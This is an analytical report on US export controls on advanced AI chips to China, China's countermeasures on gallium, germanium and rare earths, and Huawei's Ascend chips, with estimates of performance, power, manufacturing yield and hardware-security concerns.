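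- Systems used only to rank or suggest products and content are exempt, but not systems that generate new content.
- BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule requires licences for these sales but does not ban them. How strict the rule is will depend on how many licences BIS grants. The National Law Review's lawyers conclude that it does not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip installed in the United States, because that chip has never been exported.

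Its legal basis may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed new legislation. The bill has not become law. BIS also now says that a 2023 rule already restricted some remote access. The rule covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company, which BIS reads to include chips in a foreign data centre where Chinese companies use more than half the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. An operator that relied on the earlier advice could reasonably complain.

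### The first two weeks

The clearest early evidence comes from company warnings and delayed deals that Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) collected for The Straits Times in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. Tencent said that reduced access to computing could lengthen the time needed to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model. Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-east Asia.

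Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing. If the companies lost all of it, they would need about 43% more computing at home to replace it (30 ÷ 70). That would be hard to find, because China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most because they may have to rent computing from their larger rivals.

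The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would considerably ease Chinese companies' chip shortage. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress projected that these companies would have access to the equivalent of about one million H100s overseas at the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later. Measured by TPP, the waiting H200s equal 60% of the 2026 figure. Beijing is therefore accepting part of the shortage to make its companies buy domestic chips.

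UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China* reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by between $44 billion and $62 billion. Kress said overall revenue would not suffer because demand elsewhere was strong.

### Smuggling and the rented Blackwells

Some chips reach China illegally. These sales go unreported, so any total, including the Financial Times figure mentioned earlier, is a guess. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* links the November rule to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. Malaysia, a common transit point, said the same month that its data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

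Investigators have also started looking for evidence in the models themselves. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China.

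Even if the study is right, it doesn't prove that chips were smuggled. According to UA.News, TechCrunch reported that leading Chinese labs had gained access to Blackwell chips outside China, and a model trained in a rented Malaysian data centre would presumably show the same patterns. The difference between renting and smuggling matters for policy because a rented chip passes any location check, and only a rule about who may use it has any effect.

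White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that the government would tighten controls further if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese models?

The export controls have probably made training in China slower and more expensive, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. Tencent and Alibaba have commercial reasons to complain about the rules, but their warnings about future delays are more believable because admitting to a delay also worries their investors. Chinese analysts, who have little reason to exaggerate the controls' effect, also expect a lasting gap. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist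 for quite some time", which he attributes to the high cost of large training clusters.

The record before November 2026 is a poor test of how much chips matter, because Chinese developers had so many legal and illegal ways to get access to Nvidia's. If their models kept up, the reason may be that chips matter less than Washington thought, or only that the controls leaked. Distillation makes the record even harder to interpret. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to chips, together with efforts to stop distillation, could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027. If the gap does widen, outsiders will find it hard to tell which of the two caused it.

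The controls should also hinder training a model more than running one. Training a leading model requires thousands of fast chips working closely together, while a company can run a finished model on many smaller groups of weaker chips. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted by Tao, says that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already do much of the work of running models. The controls may therefore delay China's next large model by months but hardly affect how many people can use the current one.

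### Security, supply and market share

The American government's main argument is military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the rules restrict technology that China could use to modernise its armed forces in ways that threaten the United States and its allies. The same chips can be used to train chatbots and military systems, and BIS can't reliably see how a chip is used after delivery, so it controls how much computing power China gets. This approach makes the rules easier to apply but also affects many harmless users, such as shops and hospitals. The 2024 goal of impairing China's chip industry goes further than denying chips to an army and gives Chinese officials some grounds for calling the policy economic.

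China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the new rule, accusing it of interfering in normal trade and destabilising the global supply chain. Both charges have some basis. A Malaysian operator that broke no Malaysian law can lose its supply of chips because of its customers' nationality, and a Chinese company can't plan a five-year project around a chip that the United States stopped, allowed and restricted again within two years. But the ministry's argument is harder to accept for the H200s in Hong Kong, because China itself is keeping them out.

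The chip industry argues that the controls created Nvidia's strongest Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told AP that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. For 2025, the research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at about 40%, roughly level with Huawei, while Hutong's Wang put it at 55%. Estimates can differ depending on whether analysts count chips, revenue or computing power. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to around 8% in 2026.

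BIS accepted part of the industry's case when it allowed H200 sales to China. It announced the change in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), in which its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese programmers who keep using Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers.

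This might have worked in 2022, but China's response to the H200 is strong evidence that it wouldn't work now. Digi24's *China interzice cipurile AI americane din centrele de date*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report, says that in late 2025, before Trump approved the H200, the Chinese government ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. An American licence can't restore Nvidia's market if Beijing doesn't want the chips. The controls helped bring about China's domestic-chip policy, but lifting them would probably not end it.

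### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has used its own position in the supply chain in much the same way. It produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium, most of its germanium and roughly 90% of its refined rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Gallium goes into radio and power chips, germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses, and rare earths into the strong magnets in precision motors. An AI processor is mostly silicon, but the factories that make it and the data centres that run it need all of these materials.

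China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced the HBM controls, the ministry banned exports of both to the United States. It extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths in April 2025.

The two governments' measures then became openly linked. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls, including a licence requirement for some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths make up as little as 0.1% of the value. That requirement copied the American foreign direct product rule. China said it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, China suspended the new controls for a year and paused the gallium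 and germanium ban. The United States suspended its ownership rule until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

That exchange shows that China's controls can win concessions, which its complaints about chip rules had failed to do. China's controls may not work for as long as the American ones, though. Other countries can recover gallium as a by-product of making aluminium, and the United States uses only about 20 tonnes a year, little enough to stockpile. Building new rare-earth refineries takes several years, whereas ASML needed about two decades to turn EUV into a commercial machine, and a country cut off from ASML can't buy one elsewhere.

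## Domestic chips: Huawei Ascend and China's policy of controllable technology

China can't buy EUV machines, and its companies can't count on buying Nvidia's chips from one year to the next. The government wants AI to run on controllable technology (*zizhu kekong*, 自主可控), meaning technology designed, produced and maintained without depending on foreign suppliers. Huawei, the telecoms company behind the Ascend line of AI processors, leads this effort. "We can't be at the mercy of others forever," Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2026, according to Mint.

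Few products meet the definition completely. Huawei designed its newest processor, the Ascend 950, but its small control processors use an instruction set from the British company Arm, according to *ascend 910*, the researcher Lockwood's notes on the product line. Chinese factories still rely on imported lithography machines for their most advanced chips, and Huawei hasn't disclosed who makes the 950's memory.

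### Lists, guidance and state money

The policy is older than the dispute over AI chips. Government offices have been replacing foreign computers and software for years, and in December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of processors and operating systems approved for public procurement, all from Chinese companies. According to press reports, the government first put AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, on a procurement list in late 2025.

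Private companies don't have to buy from such lists, so officials mostly influence them through guidance, such as the August 2025 notices against the H20 and the later advice to buy the H200 only when absolutely necessary. Guidance lets officials make an exception for a company that needs Nvidia chips to train a model, without changing a published rule. It also makes planning harder, because a company can't be sure what officials will accept next year. By contrast, the government has ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

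These measures create demand for domestic chips, and the state also finances their supply through investment funds. The third round of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, started in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. It buys stakes in companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment.

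### The engineers' diagnosis

*Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China*, a 2026 paper by Wang Zhihong, Gong Zhenwei and colleagues in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, identifies five weak points in China's high-density computing. High density here means getting as much useful computing as possible from a given amount of space, energy and money.

| Weak point | Diagnosis | Proposed remedy |
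|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | China lacks EUV machines, leading design software and some key materials | Concentrate research on processes below 7 nanometres, EUV and Chinese design tools |
| Hardware | Memory and links between chips hold processors back | Move from HBM2E to HBM3 memory and develop faster links |
| Software | Foreign companies lead the main tools, and Chinese ones have few contributors | Form an open-source alliance and write compilers that work on many chips |
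| Energy | Dense racks strain the grid, and most clean power is in the west | Use liquid cooling, and build solar and wind power beside western data centres |
| Network security | Foreign hardware may contain backdoors, and open-source software has flaws | Use domestic chips in critical sectors and test foreign ones strictly |

Wang Zhihong and colleagues also want compulsory targets for the share of domestic parts. For finance, energy and defence, they recommend processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, or LoongArch, a Chinese one. They claim this would prevent backdoors at the source.

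Their evidence on supply is stronger than their evidence on backdoors. They treat the alleged backdoor in the H20 as a known problem, although the regulator published no test results. They also cite seven flaws that Nvidia confirmed in January 2025, but those were vulnerabilities, which any chipmaker can introduce by accident.

### The 950 and 960 generations

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910, launched in 2019, with EUV lithography. American rules ended that arrangement in 2020, and SMIC now makes the processor parts of the 910's successor, the 910C, without EUV.

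*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, September 2025) sets out a plan for the next three generations of Ascend chips. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor design but different memory, because a language model does two kinds of work. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which requires a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the reply token by token, which requires fast memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is for processing prompts and recommending products. The 950DT has faster memory and is for generating replies and training.

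The table uses the updated plan from *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Tom's Hardware). One petaflop (PF) is a quadrillion operations per second.

| Chip | Planned or actual release | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 PF | 2 PF | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 PF | 2 PF | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
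| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 PF | 4 PF | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 PF | 8 PF | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia R200 | late 2026 | 17.5 PF | 35–50 PF | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |

Huawei originally planned one Ascend 960 for late 2027. It now plans two versions, and has brought the 960DT forward by three quarters and the 960PR by one, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029. Huawei has lowered the 970's planned 8-bit speed from 4 to 3.6 petaflops but raised its 4-bit speed from 8 to 14 petaflops. That change mostly helps with running finished models, where 4-bit arithmetic is more common than in training.

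The 960DT should match the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's 2023 H200 about three years later, with twice the memory and twice the memory speed. The H200's ordinary 16-bit speed is about 1 PF, and doubling that for 8 bits gives about 2 PF. Tom's Hardware credits the H200 with 4 PF at 8 bits, which would make it twice as fast as the 960DT, but that figure appears to include a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. The 960DT would have about a ninth of the R200's 8-bit speed.

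Products can fall short of the headline figures. Huawei sells the 950PR on a card called the Atlas 350, with 28 of the chip's computing cores enabled, 112 GB of memory and an 8-bit speed of 0.80 PF. Its memory bandwidth is 1.4 terabytes a second. Running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the card could write at most 20 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 57 on the H20. The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* reports that the 950PR significantly outperforms the H20, which is plausible for reading prompts but not for writing tokens. The 950DT has about the same memory bandwidth as the H20.

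### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei's main answer to slower chips is to use more of them. Its SuperPoDs are groups of cabinets whose processors can read each other's memory directly, so that software can treat them as one large computer. To run one layer of a model, the software divides the layer's weights among many chips. Each chip multiplies its share, and the chips then exchange results before starting the next layer. Roughly, the time for one step is

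t = W/(ns) + c,

where W is the amount of arithmetic, n the number of chips, s the speed of each and c the time they spend exchanging data.

Suppose 1,000 fast chips complete a step in 100 milliseconds, with 80 spent on arithmetic and 20 on communication. Replacing them with 2,000 chips of half the speed leaves the arithmetic at 80 milliseconds. If communication now takes 30, the step takes 110. Getting back to 100 would require about 2,290 chips, even if communication stayed at 30. Extra chips stop helping once communication takes up most of the time, so Huawei has put much of its effort into the links between chips.

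Those links use a common protocol called UnifiedBus, which Xu says carries data between cabinets in 2.1 microseconds, over distances of more than 200 metres. Wang Zhihong and colleagues hope that connecting separate data centres will make up for weak chips, and they cite a 2025 experiment that trained a large model this way. But light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, more than 2,000 times as long as Huawei's figure. Distant centres can therefore train a model together only if they exchange data much less often.

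The Atlas 900, launched in March 2025, links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. Mint reports that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its AI systems to more than 370 customers by September 2026. The Atlas 950, due in late 2026, links up to 8,192 chips, the 950DT model, in 160 cabinets. According to Xu, it has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, a rack with 72 processor packages. By that figure, it takes about 17 Huawei chips to match one Nvidia package (8,192 ÷ 72 ÷ 6.7).

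Xu's comparison makes Huawei's system look stronger than it is, because Nvidia's customers also connect many racks. A SuperPoD's fast links do connect many more chips than those in one Nvidia rack, which helps with models too large for a few processors. Other Chinese companies are building similar systems. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes the Dawning 8000, a 100,000-card domestic cluster that the Chinese computer maker Sugon showed in July.

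More chips also mean more failures. If each chip failed once every five years on average, one of the Atlas 950's 8,192 chips would fail about every five hours. An Nvidia system with the same computing power would have about 480 packages and, at the same failure rate, would lose one about every four days. Huawei claims in a press release (Huawei, 2026) that a later 4,096-chip system, the Atlas 960E, has 99.8% availability, which would mean about 17 hours of downtime a year. Some data-centre operators told Mint that the communications and software such systems need are difficult to get right.

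### The cost in power

TrendForce gives the Atlas 350's power use as 600 watts, about 1.5 times an H20's. The GB200 rack that Nvidia began selling a year earlier uses about 120 kilowatts, according to Wang Zhihong and colleagues. Its 72 processors each do about 5 PF at 8 bits, or 360 PF in total. Matching that with Atlas 350 cards would take

360 / 0.804 ≈ 448 cards, and 448 × 600 watts ≈ 269 kilowatts.

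The Huawei cards alone would therefore use more than twice as much power as the entire Nvidia rack. The real difference is probably larger, because the Huawei figure leaves out cooling, the main processors and the links between cards. Nvidia had also released newer systems by the time the Atlas 350 went on sale in March 2026. Both calculations use peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach.

Links can add a lot to power use. Huawei says that the Atlas 960E saves over 550 kilowatts by replacing 48,000 separate optical modules with parts close to the processors that convert electrical signals to light. That is about 134 watts for each of its 4,096 chips, so links with ordinary modules would have used at least that much per chip.

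The extra electricity is still cheap next to the hardware. In the example, the cards use 149 kilowatts more than the Nvidia rack, or about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours a year. At half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 650,000 yuan. The 448 cards cost about 36 million yuan at September's price of around 80,000 yuan each, so the extra electricity adds less than 2% a year. For a country with enough power stations, supplying that electricity is much easier than finding factories to make 448 cards in place of 72 Nvidia processors.

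### Factories and memory

*华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, quotes senior Huawei executive Yu Chengdong as saying that China's advanced factories can't meet demand for both phone and AI chips. SMIC makes the most advanced of these chips with older lithography, and China's own EUV machines are still in development. Tom's Hardware blames Huawei's shortage on SMIC's difficulty increasing output on its 7- and 6-nanometre-class processes.

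Extra exposures leave more chips with defects. A simple estimate of the share of working chips is

Y = e^(−AD),

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D the number of serious defects per square centimetre. For a chip of 6 square centimetres and D = 0.2, about 30% work. If the extra exposures double the defects, only 9% do. Dividing the chip into two pieces of 3 square centimetres brings the yield of each piece back to 30%, and the factory can throw away bad pieces before joining the good ones. These numbers are only an illustration, but they explain why Huawei builds the 950 from two smaller processor pieces. It also sells versions with fewer working cores, which lets it use some chips that have defects.

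High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be an even tighter limit. Wang Zhihong and colleagues credit the Chinese company CXMT with a breakthrough in HBM2 but describe a large gap between it and Micron's newer HBM3E. According to *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report in The Standard, people in the industry say Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy HBM on the grey market, usually at several times the price paid abroad. Huawei says it designed the 950's memory itself but does not say where or how it is made.

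The shortage has raised prices across the industry. Reuters' sources say that Huawei's quotes for the 950DT rose by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) a card. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also raised their prices. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, puts the 950DT's increase at 60%. The figures may differ because customers with different contracts received different quotes. Both reports show that buyers who switch from Nvidia to a domestic chip still depend on one that is in short supply.

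Huawei has responded by limiting exports. In September Xu said the company had no plan for a full international expansion because it couldn't meet demand in China. He also thought Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, but Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* notes that Huawei gave no figures for this. Even a large market share would be weak evidence of sufficient supply, because the government is discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

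### Running models is easier than training them

Moving a program from Nvidia to Ascend takes more than changing the card, because most AI software for Nvidia's chips relies on CUDA, Nvidia's collection of programming tools. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Engineers have to replace or rewrite the parts that depend on CUDA, check that the results still agree, and find out why some operations have become slow. Wang Zhihong and colleagues find that Chinese tools are incomplete and that too few people outside the companies contribute to them.

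Huawei has tried to make switching from Nvidia easier. Xu promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025, and the 950 supports a programming style closer to what Nvidia's customers know. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek has also released tools that let developers use the same Python interface for both companies' chips. Such tools reduce rewriting, but someone still has to write fast low-level code for each chip, and write more when a new kind of model needs a new operation.

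Developers can run a finished model on a fairly small group of chips. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 800 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of eight Atlas 350 cards or six 950DTs, with a little space left for users' conversations. If one group fails, the developer can send requests to another. DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and large Chinese internet companies rushed to order the 950 after V4's release.

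Training tolerates errors less well than running a finished model does. Thousands of chips have to repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights, and a fault in one can delay the others or force the whole group to restart from an earlier saved copy. Small differences in rounding can also build up over weeks. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still relied largely on Nvidia's chips for training, but used more domestic chips to run the finished models. Support for V4 on Ascend is therefore good evidence that Huawei's chips can run a leading model, but not that DeepSeek could have trained it on them.

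DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, also to run its models. At the September price, the cards would cost about $6 billion before any discount. Their combined rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic would match that of about 9,000 Nvidia R200s. Xu expects many Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT in 2027, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. A published account of a large training run, including its failures and restarts, would be much better evidence.

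### Does a domestic chip improve security?

Domestic production reduces the risk of a sudden cut-off, because Washington can't revoke an export licence for a chip made in China. But the United States can still disrupt production through the supply chain. SMIC needs spare parts and service for its imported machines, and a crackdown on grey-market memory could leave finished processors without HBM. The risk falls as China replaces each of these imports, so a target for the share of domestic components makes more sense than labelling the finished card as domestic.

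Whether Ascend chips ease the worry about backdoors depends on who is buying. The Chinese government has legal power over Huawei and could demand the complete design of an Ascend chip. Its inspectors could then check a finished chip against the design, which they can't do with an H20. They would still have to understand the design and trust that Huawei had not hidden anything in it. A private Chinese company without access to the design has to trust Huawei as it once had to trust Nvidia. Malaysia, which is considering the 910C for a national AI project, faces the question of whether a Chinese chip has a backdoor, just as the Chinese regulator did with the American H20.

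An open instruction set such as RISC-V doesn't rule out backdoors either. It is a public list of the commands a processor must support, and a chip can follow the list and still contain an undocumented circuit. The claim by Wang Zhihong and colleagues that domestic designs prevent backdoors at the root is therefore too strong, though those designs do give China more control over the people and companies that could add a backdoor.

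They also do little about accidental flaws. A British government centre spent years examining the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment, and in 2019 its oversight board reported serious and systematic defects in the company's software engineering. British officials did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. The finding shows that code can have serious flaws even when nobody planted a backdoor, but it is old and concerns different products, so it is not evidence that Ascend is insecure.

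A useful evaluation of Ascend would have to test the firmware, the drivers and CANN together. Wang Zhihong and colleagues list faults that researchers have found in GPUs, such as leaving a program's data in memory after the program finishes. In a SuperPoD, where thousands of chips can read a shared pool of memory, a failure to separate customers could expose much more data than on a single card. Publishing CANN's source code helps outsiders look for such faults, but for the compiler, which translates developers' code for the chip, Huawei promised to open only the interfaces, not the source code.

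The paper proposes strict testing, from design to final assembly, for foreign chips that China can't yet replace. Applying the same tests to domestic chips would do more for security, because banks and power companies are supposed to rely on those chips.

Relying on fewer suppliers creates another weakness. If nearly every Chinese data centre used Ascend and CANN, a single flaw could affect them all. ByteDance reduces this risk somewhat by buying from Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX. Chips with different designs are less likely to share a bug, but they can still run short for the same reason, as the simultaneous price rises showed. A ban on foreign chips also prevents companies from switching to a foreign supplier if a domestic chip proves faulty.

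### A second source in America and Europe

The United States and the European Union also subsidise chip factories, but they don't try to replace every foreign part. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories, including up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's plants in Arizona. TSMC produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there in October 2025, but still relied on Taiwan for advanced packaging. A plant in Arizona can keep working through an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan. It offers less protection against a problem within TSMC, which runs the plants in both places. The act also funded Intel and Samsung, which would be more independent alternatives.

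A second source doesn't have to supply everything. American buyers can keep using TSMC's factories in Taiwan while the new plants grow, and the new plants can use Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory. This costs much less than rebuilding the whole chain and doesn't require anyone to use a slower chip. It also leaves the United States dependent on its allies, which is easier for it to accept than for China because American rules already influence what many of those suppliers can sell.

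Europe's plans are at an earlier stage. The first European Chips Act, from 2023, led to €700 million in EU funding for the Belgian research centre Imec to develop 2-nanometre technology. The law firm Jindu (金杜, 2026), citing a Politico report from May, describes a draft second act that would encourage private investment in advanced chip design and manufacturing and add stronger tools for handling supply crises. Officials were also discussing a factory for advanced AI chips, possibly a "one-nanometre" plant in Germany by 2035, but had not decided where to build it or who would pay.

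Demand may be a bigger obstacle than money. Intel shelved a large German factory in 2024 for financial reasons. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has warned that without enough European customers, new plants might sell most of their output abroad. A factory that only becomes important in a crisis still needs regular orders to keep its engineers and machines busy. Huawei has more orders than it can fill, partly because Beijing has discouraged the company's customers from buying Nvidia's chips. European governments could guarantee some orders through public purchasing, but they would have to pay more or accept a less suitable chip if the local factory couldn't match TSMC.
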